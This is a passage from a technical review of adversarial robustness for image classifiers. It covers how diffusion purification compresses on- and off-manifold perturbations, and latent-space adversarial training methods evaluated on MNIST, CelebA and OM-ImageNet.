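where δ is the attacker's change, γ grows with the noise level t*, C depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and S depends on how large the score can be. Without noise, γ is zero and only ‖δ‖ remains. The limit is never below ‖δ‖, so it cannot guarantee that purification brings an attacked image any closer to the original.

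Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024) proved in *LoRID* that the distance between the purified and clean images is, on average, at least the smallest error any denoiser could achieve at that noise level, minus ‖δ‖. Once the noise has destroyed enough information, even an ideal denoiser cannot return the clean image exactly. Their formula for the smallest error applies to a signal with only two possible values, so for photographs it indicates the trend but not the size of the error. They also argue that many short rounds of adding and removing noise do less damage than one long round with the same total number of steps. Their defense typically uses 10 to 40 rounds.

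Nie and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments on CIFAR-10. As they increased t*, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best t* was 0.075 for ordinary ℓ2 attacks, 0.1 for ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, and 0.15 for StAdv, an attack that slightly warps the image.

### Purified images end further from the original

Diffusion purification can move an attacked image further from the clean one, although an intuitive explanation is that it moves the image back. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) tested a purifier on CIFAR-10 that takes 100 steps to add noise and 100 to remove it. An attack with a budget of 8/255 moved images an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals, and purification increased that average to 3.64. The largest change to any colour value grew from 0.03 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to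 1, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.80.

Liu and Wei then replaced the attack with random noise of different sizes. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance from the clean image at each stage.

| Perturbation | At the start | After adding noise | After denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1.1 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Random, about the same size | 1.0 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Random, 4 times as large | 4.0 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
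| Random, 8 times as large | 8.0 | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| Random, 16 times as large | 16.1 | 17.6 | 9.3 |

The purifier brought images closer to the originals only when the perturbation was much larger than a normal attack. For small perturbations, purified images ended about 3.6 from the originals whether the perturbation was adversarial or random, so most of that distance must come from the purifier. Similarly, on ImageNet, attacked images started about 3.5 from the originals and ended about 17.7 away.

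A nearest-point projection, by contrast, would return an image at most 2e from the clean one if the clean image lies on the manifold and the attack has length e (the bound derived earlier). Here 2e is about 2.2, well below 3.6. So the guarantee that a perfect projection gives classifiers with no errors within 2e does not carry over to diffusion purification.

### What happens when the noise is held fixed

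Comparing D(x + η, ξ) with D(x, ξ), the purified versions of the perturbed and clean images under the same noise ξ, shows whether the purifier has removed the perturbation η. If the two are almost identical, it has, even if both are far from x. The distance between D(x + η, ξ) and x does not show whether η survived, because the purifier would have moved the clean image too.

Liu and Wei made this comparison by fixing the random seeds. They started with a cloud of randomly perturbed copies of a clean image, at an average distance of 1.004 from the cloud's centre. Purification increased this distance to 3.282 when each copy received new noise, but reduced it to 0.241 when every copy received the same noise. They estimated that the purifier's noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as the differences between the copies did.

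They call the ratio of the two lengths the compression rate:

CR = ‖D(x + η, ξ) − D(x, ξ)‖ / ‖η‖

A rate of 1 means the perturbation keeps its full length, and a rate of 0 means it is removed entirely. Projection onto a flat manifold has a rate of 1 for perturbations along the manifold and 0 for perturbations perpendicular to it. A diffusion purifier could have nearly the same rates even though it also shifts every image by a random amount. It would then fail against on-manifold perturbations much as projection does.

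The average rate for random perturbations was 0.23. The rate fell from 0.55 to 0.20 and robust accuracy under fixed noise rose from 0.1% to 35.3% as Liu and Wei increased the number of noise steps from 10 to 150. At the usual 100 steps, robust accuracy was 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise.

Removing about three-quarters of a perturbation gives only modest protection because ordinary classifiers are fragile. On the same images, an attack with 23% of the normal budget would reduce the undefended classifier's accuracy to about 28%. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion, that purifiers resist attacks mainly through randomness and can be weak at removing perturbations. One of their purifiers used random noise only in the noising stage, and it lost almost all its robustness when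 the attacker knew that noise.

Liu and Wei also used the average compression rate to predict robust accuracy. The predictions for three types of purifier were 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and the measured values were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. Attacks did better than predicted against the first two. Liu and Wei mention uneven compression as a possible reason, since an attacker could find directions that the purifier compresses less than average. But they note that accuracy changes very quickly around these compression rates, so a small error in the rate could have the same effect.

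### The Gaussian case

A simple model shows why compression might depend on direction. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The score at x is then −Σ⁻¹(x − μ), and a step of size h in that direction changes x to

x − hΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

Now take the same step from the perturbed point x + η. Subtracting one result from the other cancels x and μ, so the step changes the perturbation to

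η − hΣ⁻¹η

If η points along a principal direction of the data with variance s², then Σ⁻¹η = η/s². Each step therefore multiplies the perturbation by

1 − h/s²

Realistic images vary a lot along the manifold and very little away from it, so on-manifold directions have a large s² and off-manifold directions a small one. With h = 0.005, the results are as follows:

| Direction | Variance s² | Share kept per step | Share kept after ten steps |
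|---|---|---|---|
| Along the manifold | 1 | 0.995 | 95% |
| Off the manifold | 0.01 | 0.5 | about 0.1% |

Testing with random perturbations can hide this difference. Suppose, as in Liu and Wei's simulation, that 40 of 3,072 directions lie along the manifold. A random perturbation has only about 11% of its length in those 40 directions. After ten steps, about 11% of the original length remains, nearly all of it along the manifold. This purifier would therefore remove 89% of a random perturbation but only 5% of an on-manifold attack.

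In their simulation, Liu and Wei tracked a random perturbation for 100 steps with h = 0.001. Its compression rate started near the off-manifold value and ended near the on-manifold value, as expected once the off-manifold part is gone. They list 0.01 as the off-manifold standard deviation, but this must be the variance, because a standard deviation of 0.01 would make the perturbation grow ninefold at every step.

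Even in this model, the on-manifold part of the perturbation survives only because the process stops early. After 1,000 steps with h = 0.005, less than 1% of it would remain. But the same steps would also shrink the differences between realistic images, since those differences lie along the manifold too. The purifier would therefore turn every image into nearly the same picture.

### From the Gaussian case to diffusion models

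In a diffusion purifier, each step that adds noise first multiplies the image by √α, where α is slightly less than 1. If the clean and perturbed images receive the same noise, it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so each step shrinks the perturbation slightly and equally in all directions. Liu and Wei calculate that this stage shrinks the perturbation by about 10% in total, far too little to explain a compression rate of 0.23.

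Most of the compression must come from denoising. Each denoising step changes the image x to

(1/√α) · (x − γ · n(x)) + new noise

where n(x) is the network's estimate of the noise in x and γ is a small positive number. The estimate n(x) is the score multiplied by a negative number. Consider a small perturbation in a direction where n changes at a rate λ, so that adding η to x adds λη to n(x). The denoising step multiplies this perturbation by

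(1/√α) · (1 − γλ)

The factor 1/√α cancels the √α from the matching noising step, which leaves 1 − γλ. This has the same form as the Gaussian result, with γλ in place of h/s². Where λ is close to zero, nearly all of the perturbation remains.

Liu and Wei assume that λ is small in a few dozen directions, which they call on-manifold, and large in all the others, which they call off-manifold. They conclude that purification removes off-manifold perturbations and preserves on-manifold ones. To check this, they followed a random perturbation through a real diffusion model. As in the simulation, its compression rate started near the predicted off-manifold value and moved towards the on-manifold one.

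Other research supports the assumption about λ, at least when the noise is small. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) proves that, as the noise approaches zero, the score near the manifold becomes almost perpendicular to it. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) likewise separates on-manifold from off-manifold directions by how quickly the score changes.

The conclusion still has several weaknesses:

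- It partly follows from the definition. If on-manifold directions are those with a small λ, perturbations along them must survive. It remains to be shown that these are the directions in which real images vary.
- A purifier starts denoising from an image that has moved about 9 units, so results for very small noise may not apply. The small-λ directions can also change from one step to the next.
- The score can have a component along the manifold where some realistic images are more common than others. This component could push an on-manifold adversarial example towards more typical images, and possibly out of the region of errors.
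- Following a random perturbation shows what remains of it. An attacker would choose a particular on-manifold direction because the classifier fails there, and neither experiment measured the compression of such an attack.

Images plausibly have only a few on-manifold directions, and the random-perturbation results fit this assumption well. These results make it likely that on-manifold perturbations shrink much less than off-manifold ones, but they do not measure the compression rate for on-manifold attacks.

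Nie and colleagues' results for StAdv offer a small hint that diffusion purification may be less effective against on-manifold perturbations. StAdv bends images, which is closer to the shifts and rotations that Stutz and colleagues used as on-manifold attacks than changing colour values is. With t* at 0.125, DiffPure's reported robust accuracy was 55% against StAdv, compared with 70% and 71% against ordinary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. However, the budgets are not comparable, and Nie and colleagues suggest that StAdv changes the images more.

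### Do purifiers restore the original input?

In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* examined how purifiers respond to perturbations at each point in an image. The researchers randomly raised or lowered every colour value by 16/255, repeated this five times, and compared the purified results with the purified clean image. Because many purifiers' outputs vary randomly, they averaged ten runs for each version.

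The researchers sorted the colour values into three groups. They called a value "purified" if its output never changed by more than 2/255, "smooth" if its output always moved in the same direction even though the input moved both ways, and "sensitive" otherwise. Many values were smooth and fewer were purified, so the researchers conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation.

For diffusion purifiers, some of the smooth values may be a side effect of the method. Liu and Wei's ImageNet distances correspond to a typical change of roughly 10/255 per colour value. If most of that change is random, averaging ten runs would still leave an error of about 3/255, above the 2/255 threshold. All five comparisons also used the same purified clean image, so an error in that image would push all five in the same direction. The maps are better evidence that purifiers fail to restore the input than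 of how purifiers change it. They also provide little evidence about the manifold, since the perturbations were random.

The same paper gives stronger evidence that some perturbations survive purification. An ordinary attack on the classifier alone, with a budget of 4/255, succeeded against DiffPure 6.0% of the time, little more than the 4.8% error rate on clean images. Attacks built through a simpler diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, without access to DiffPure, succeeded against it 63.6% of the time. If Liu and Wei's theory is right, the surviving perturbations should lie mostly along the manifold, but the researchers did not measure their direction.

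### A direct test

Tests on generated images do not settle the question, because an image made from scratch has no clean original from which to calculate a compression rate. FONTS, the dataset of letters described earlier, would allow a direct test because its drawing program defines the true manifold. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Train a classifier and a diffusion purifier on FONTS. Attack the classifier along the manifold, by changing only the shift, shear, scale and rotation of each letter.
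2. For each successful attack, make an off-manifold attack and a random perturbation of the same ℓ2 length, starting from the same clean image.
3. Purify the clean image and all three altered versions with the same noise, and calculate the compression rate of each perturbation. Repeat this with many noise draws and several noise levels.
4. Record how often the classifier labels each purified image correctly, including the purified clean image.

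The theory predicts a compression rate near 1 for the on-manifold attacks and a much lower rate for the other two perturbations. If all three shrank by similar amounts, the theory would be wrong. If the on-manifold attacks kept most of their length but stopped fooling the classifier, the purifier's random movement would be providing the protection. The next step would then be to let the attacker optimise over many noise draws, as Jalal and colleagues did against Defense-GAN.

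For photographs, researchers would have to estimate the on-manifold directions. Taking them from the purifier's own score would make the test circular, because Liu and Wei define on-manifold directions by how slowly that score changes. It would be better to use a separately trained generative model, or small shifts and rotations of real photographs, which require no model.

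## Can a classifier be trained to be robust on the manifold?

Training can reduce a classifier's errors on a learned manifold, but so far attackers can still cause most of them. In the most carefully controlled experiment, which used pictures based on ImageNet photographs, even the most robust classifier misclassified more than 70% of them when an attacker changed their latent codes. Training only on latent attacks also leaves a classifier with almost no protection against ordinary attacks, so researchers usually train on both.

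### The Robust Manifold Defense

Jalal and colleagues turned their search for pairs of nearby generated images that get different outputs into a training method, the Robust Manifold Defense. Training adjusts the parameters θ of the classifier C to shrink the worst difference the search can find:

minimise over θ: μ · P(θ) + (1 − μ) · T(θ)

P(θ) = maximum over z and z′ of loss(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2h + 2e

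T(θ) is the ordinary average loss on labelled training images, and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. As before, h allows for the generator's reconstruction error and e is the perturbation budget.

Ordinary adversarial training searches for errors around each training image, in 784 dimensions for MNIST. Latent codes have far fewer dimensions, so searching over them is easier. This allows a stronger attack during training, which tends to produce a more robust classifier. The pair search can also find errors far from any training image. It needs a generator, because nearly all pairs of arbitrary pixel images look like static.

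P(θ) does not depend on the true label, so it penalises every abrupt change in the classifier's output, including a change at the real boundary between two classes. If the generator is continuous and the set of latent codes is connected, the predicted label has to switch somewhere along any path from a code for a 3 to a code for an 8, and the images on either side of the switch are almost identical. Training can make the output change more gradually there, but it cannot remove the switch unless the classifier gives every image the same label.

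Jalal and colleagues argue, from the triangle inequality, that a classifier with no bad pairs on a good learned manifold has no adversarial examples near real images. That follows if the input is projected onto the manifold before classification, but not if the classifier receives the attacked input directly, as theirs does on MNIST. In the two-dimensional example, sign(x₁ + 0.5 + 3x₂) is correct everywhere on the manifold, but without projection a perturbation of about 0.285 fools it. The method therefore also needs ordinary adversarial training.

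### Ten small corrections on MNIST

Jalal and colleagues started with a classifier that they had trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) against PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. It resisted the attack on every training image, but on test images its robust accuracy levelled off at about 90%. They then repeated two steps roughly ten times:

1. Find 50 bad pairs with the latent attack and take a single gradient step to reduce the differences in output, with the loss scaled down to a hundredth.
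2. Run five more epochs of ordinary adversarial training.

The table compares the result with the starting classifier and with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a classifier's outputs on clean and attacked images. All figures are robust accuracy on MNIST test images under 40 steps of PGD.

| ℓ2 budget | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES | With latent pairs |
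|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

Raising the budget from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered the accuracy of the other two classifiers by 14 and 22 percentage points, but lowered this one's by only about one point. This classifier may be that robust, or PGD may have missed some of its errors. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 40 lowered its accuracy figures by less than 0.1 points. This doesn't rule out missed errors, because extra steps don't help if the gradient points the wrong way.

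PGD can greatly overestimate robustness on MNIST. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared several attacks on three other MNIST networks at five perturbation budgets. Even the stronger of two versions of PGD gave a robust accuracy that was on average 10.11% higher than the lowest figure from any attack, and 50.4% higher in the worst case. Nobody seems to have published a stronger test of Jalal and colleagues' classifier, so 96.26% is best read as an upper limit.

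It is also unclear why the method worked. Ten gradient steps at a hundredth of the normal weight is very little training. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs nudge the classifier away from its current solution, so that further adversarial training can find a better one. If so, some other disturbance might work as well, but they did not test one. They also did not report how the finished MNIST classifier performed against the latent attack, so these results concern ordinary perturbations and do not directly measure errors on the manifold.

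The researchers deliberately used few latent pairs, because with too many the classifier could overfit to artifacts of the generator and do no better than chance on real digits. They tried three, five and eight epochs of ordinary training between batches of pairs, and five worked best.

### Fewer inconsistent faces

The CelebA experiment measured errors on the learned manifold. Before training, the male-or-female classifier gave different labels to the two faces in 57% of the valid generated pairs. After training, the same attack, run for the same 10,000 steps, produced different labels in 22% of pairs. The average divergence between the two outputs in a pair fell much further, from 2.47 to 0.08, where zero means identical outputs. Most of the remaining disagreements must therefore be between faces near the classifier's decision boundary, which is about the best that training on pairs can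 achieve with a connected generator.

Accuracy on clean photographs stayed at 97% without projection. With projection it rose from 84% to 90%, presumably because the classifier had become better at classifying generated faces. This helps a projection defense, whose classifier receives only generated images. Under PGD with a budget of 0.05, accuracy with projection rose from 70% to 84%, but Jalal and colleagues do not say whether the attack took the projection into account. They also trained and tested with the same generator, so the fall from 57% to 22% could partly reflect that generator's peculiarities.

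### Putting every image on the manifold

In experiments like this one, when an attacker changes a photograph's latent code, it is hard to tell whether the classifier fails because of the change or because the generator reproduced the photograph badly. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, removed the second cause by replacing the photographs.

OM-ImageNet is a dataset of labeled images that lie exactly on a generator's manifold and have known latent codes. To build it, researchers took 76,680 ImageNet pictures in ten broad classes and trained a StyleGAN, a type of GAN known for realistic images, on the 69,480 in the training set. For every picture, including the 7,200 test pictures, they searched for the code w whose generated image g(w) looked most like it, judged by both pixel differences and a learned measure of visual similarity. They then replaced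 the picture with g(w) and kept its label. The reconstruction error is zero, so any loss of accuracy under a latent attack comes from the attack.

The manifold is exact only because Lin and colleagues defined the dataset that way. It is still learned and may differ from the manifold of real photographs.

Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, attacks each image twice, once in its pixels and once in its code, and trains on both results:

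minimise over θ: the sum over images of [ max over δ of L(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max over λ of L(f(g(w + λ)), y) ]

Here δ may change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and λ may change each entry of the code by up to 0.02. Unlike the pair method, this loss uses the true label y, so it penalises wrong answers, not just inconsistent ones. This assumes that changing each entry of the code by up to 0.02 never alters what the picture shows.

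The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers on OM-ImageNet test images, with 50 steps of PGD for both attacks.

| Trained on | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Each kind of training protects almost only against its own kind of attack. Latent training raised clean accuracy, as Stutz and colleagues had found on simpler images, but the classifier's accuracy under pixel attacks was only 0.3%. Combined training kept most of both benefits. Its accuracy was one point lower than pixel training's against pixel attacks and seven points lower than latent training's against latent attacks. A version of combined training that used TRADES reached 42.6% accuracy against pixel attacks and 26.8% against latent attacks,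 with clean accuracy of 73.2%.

Xiao and colleagues also used a latent budget of 0.02 when they compared ordinary and latent attacks, and their ImageNet results match these figures after rounding. The two papers should probably count as one experiment.

The last column matters most for a projection defense, because a perfect projection onto this generator's manifold would return every latent attack unchanged. Even the classifier trained only on such attacks would then misclassify 72.5% of them, a figure that includes the errors it makes without an attack.

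### Attacks that the classifiers had not met

Lin and colleagues also tested the classifiers on OM-ImageNet and the original photographs using attacks that none of them had been trained against. Some of these attacks add adversarially chosen fog, snow or striped patterns, while others warp the image or exploit JPEG compression.

| Attack | OM-ImageNet: pixel training | OM-ImageNet: both | Photographs: pixel training | Photographs: both |
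|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 78.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 38.9% | 37.9% | 37.3% | 34.6% |
| Fog | 19.8% | 31.8% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Snow | 46.4% | 51.2% | 45.9% | 50.6% |
| Warping | 50.3% | 56.1% | 46.7% | 54.1% |
| Stripes (Gabor) | 50.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 45.4% |
| JPEG | 10.2% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 13.3% |
| ℓ2 | 42.0% | 51.4% | 39.7% | 48.4% |

Combined training helped most against fog, by 12 or 13 points, and made almost no difference against stripes. The gains were nearly as large on real photographs. However, they might not come from using on-manifold attacks. A conference reviewer asked whether they came instead from training on a wider variety of attacks, and suggested a comparison with a classifier trained on pixel attacks plus rotations and shifts. The published paper does not include that comparison.

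The reviewers also doubted whether PGD alone was a strong enough test. The final paper adds two more pixel attacks and counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all three. This lowered the combined method's accuracy only from 37.9% to 36.7%, but all three attacks follow gradients. NeurIPS's meta-review of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which sums up the conference's judgement, says "I don't believe the claim that this defense works" without giving a detailed reason. But it praises OM-ImageNet as an interesting new idea, because projection defenses are hard to evaluate when the test images do not lie on the manifold.

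That assessment seems about right. The dataset makes the trade-off between the two kinds of training easy to see, whatever the exact robust accuracies are. The latent results need more checking than the pixel results because they rely on one attack. Another reviewer wondered whether that attack might partly exploit odd behavior in the generator that no classifier should have to withstand. Lin and colleagues did not ask people to label the attacked images, so some of the remaining errors may be on images that no longer show their original class.

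The obvious next step is to put a projection in front of a classifier trained in both ways. Lin and colleagues did this in their reply to the reviewers, but their attacks did not account for the projection. Three of the four reviewers objected, according to the published NeurIPS reviews, and the experiment does not appear in the paper. So the combination that would best answer the fixed-point argument still has not been seriously tested.

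### Adversarial training with diffusion models

Diffusion models now play a large part in adversarial training, but mostly as a source of extra images, which researchers then attack in the ordinary way. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and Du, 2023) used this approach to reach 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, 4.58 points above the previous best. The DiffPure paper had reported almost the same figure, but attacks that used the full gradient lowered it. A classifier trained on generated images is easier to test, because it has no random denoising process for the attacker to differentiate through.

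*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal representations. While the classifier trains on an attacked image, an extra loss term moves its representation of that image closer to the diffusion model's. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this raised clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The classifier doesn't need the diffusion model after training, so the defense adds no computation to classifying an image.

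These gains are better tested than those of the latent methods, but they concern pixel perturbations, and adversarial training against such perturbations gave little protection on OM-ImageNet's manifold. The additional images might reduce on-manifold errors, since Stutz and colleagues found that more training data did so, but AutoAttack does not measure those errors.

A few methods use a generative model to shape the attack. In *Enhancing robust generalization through appropriate adversarial example attack intensity*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) include a purification module in the attack they train on, to keep the examples from becoming too strong. They report better robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with equal or better clean accuracy. If purification mainly removes off-manifold changes, as Liu and Wei's analysis suggests, these training examples should lie closer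 to the manifold than ordinary adversarial examples. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) keeps the usual pixel budget but steers the search towards regions that the training data support.

Training can also prepare a classifier for a denoiser's mistakes. Diffusion-denoised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an image, denoises them and takes a vote on the label. This gives a certificate that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label, whatever its direction, including along the manifold. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the most damaging errors the denoiser could make, which raises the share of images with a certificate.

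### Errors the generator cannot reach

Latent training can correct only errors on images that the generator can produce. Bau and colleagues found that a GAN trained on churches left out people, so a latent attack using that GAN cannot find misclassified images of churches with people in front of them. A poor generator also widens the distance that the Robust Manifold Defense allows between paired images, and Jalal and colleagues warn that this could make the classifier too cautious and less robust on real images.

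Results on OM-ImageNet roughly show the size of the mismatch. The classifier trained on clean generated images scored 74.7% on generated test images but only 67.2% on the photographs they came from. The classifier with combined training dropped about three points. Lin and colleagues did not run latent attacks on the photographs, which would have required reconstructing them.

One way to improve coverage is to adjust the generator to each photograph. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this for face recognition, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The method finds a latent code for a face, fine-tunes the generator to reproduce that face almost exactly, and then searches for a small change to the code that makes the system reject the match. The changes alter features such as age, expression or pose, and a limit on their size is meant to keep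 the person recognisable. Training uses a quick version of this attack and also adds pixel perturbations to the edited faces.

The trained systems' robust accuracy rose by up to 28.6% against the attack used in training, compared with at most 6.0% for defenses not designed for such edits. It rose by up to 46.3% against DiffPrivate, a latent diffusion attack not used in training. The test sets had only 216 and 156 pairs of photographs.

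Much of the larger gain may come from the pixel perturbations. Shapira and colleagues found that JPEG compression greatly weakened DiffPrivate, which suggests that it fools the system through faint noise as well as visible edits. They warn that a system trained on such examples might learn to resist the noise but remain vulnerable to the edits. Similarly, DiffPure helped against DiffPrivate but made recognition worse under the attack that edits faces through StyleGAN's latent code.
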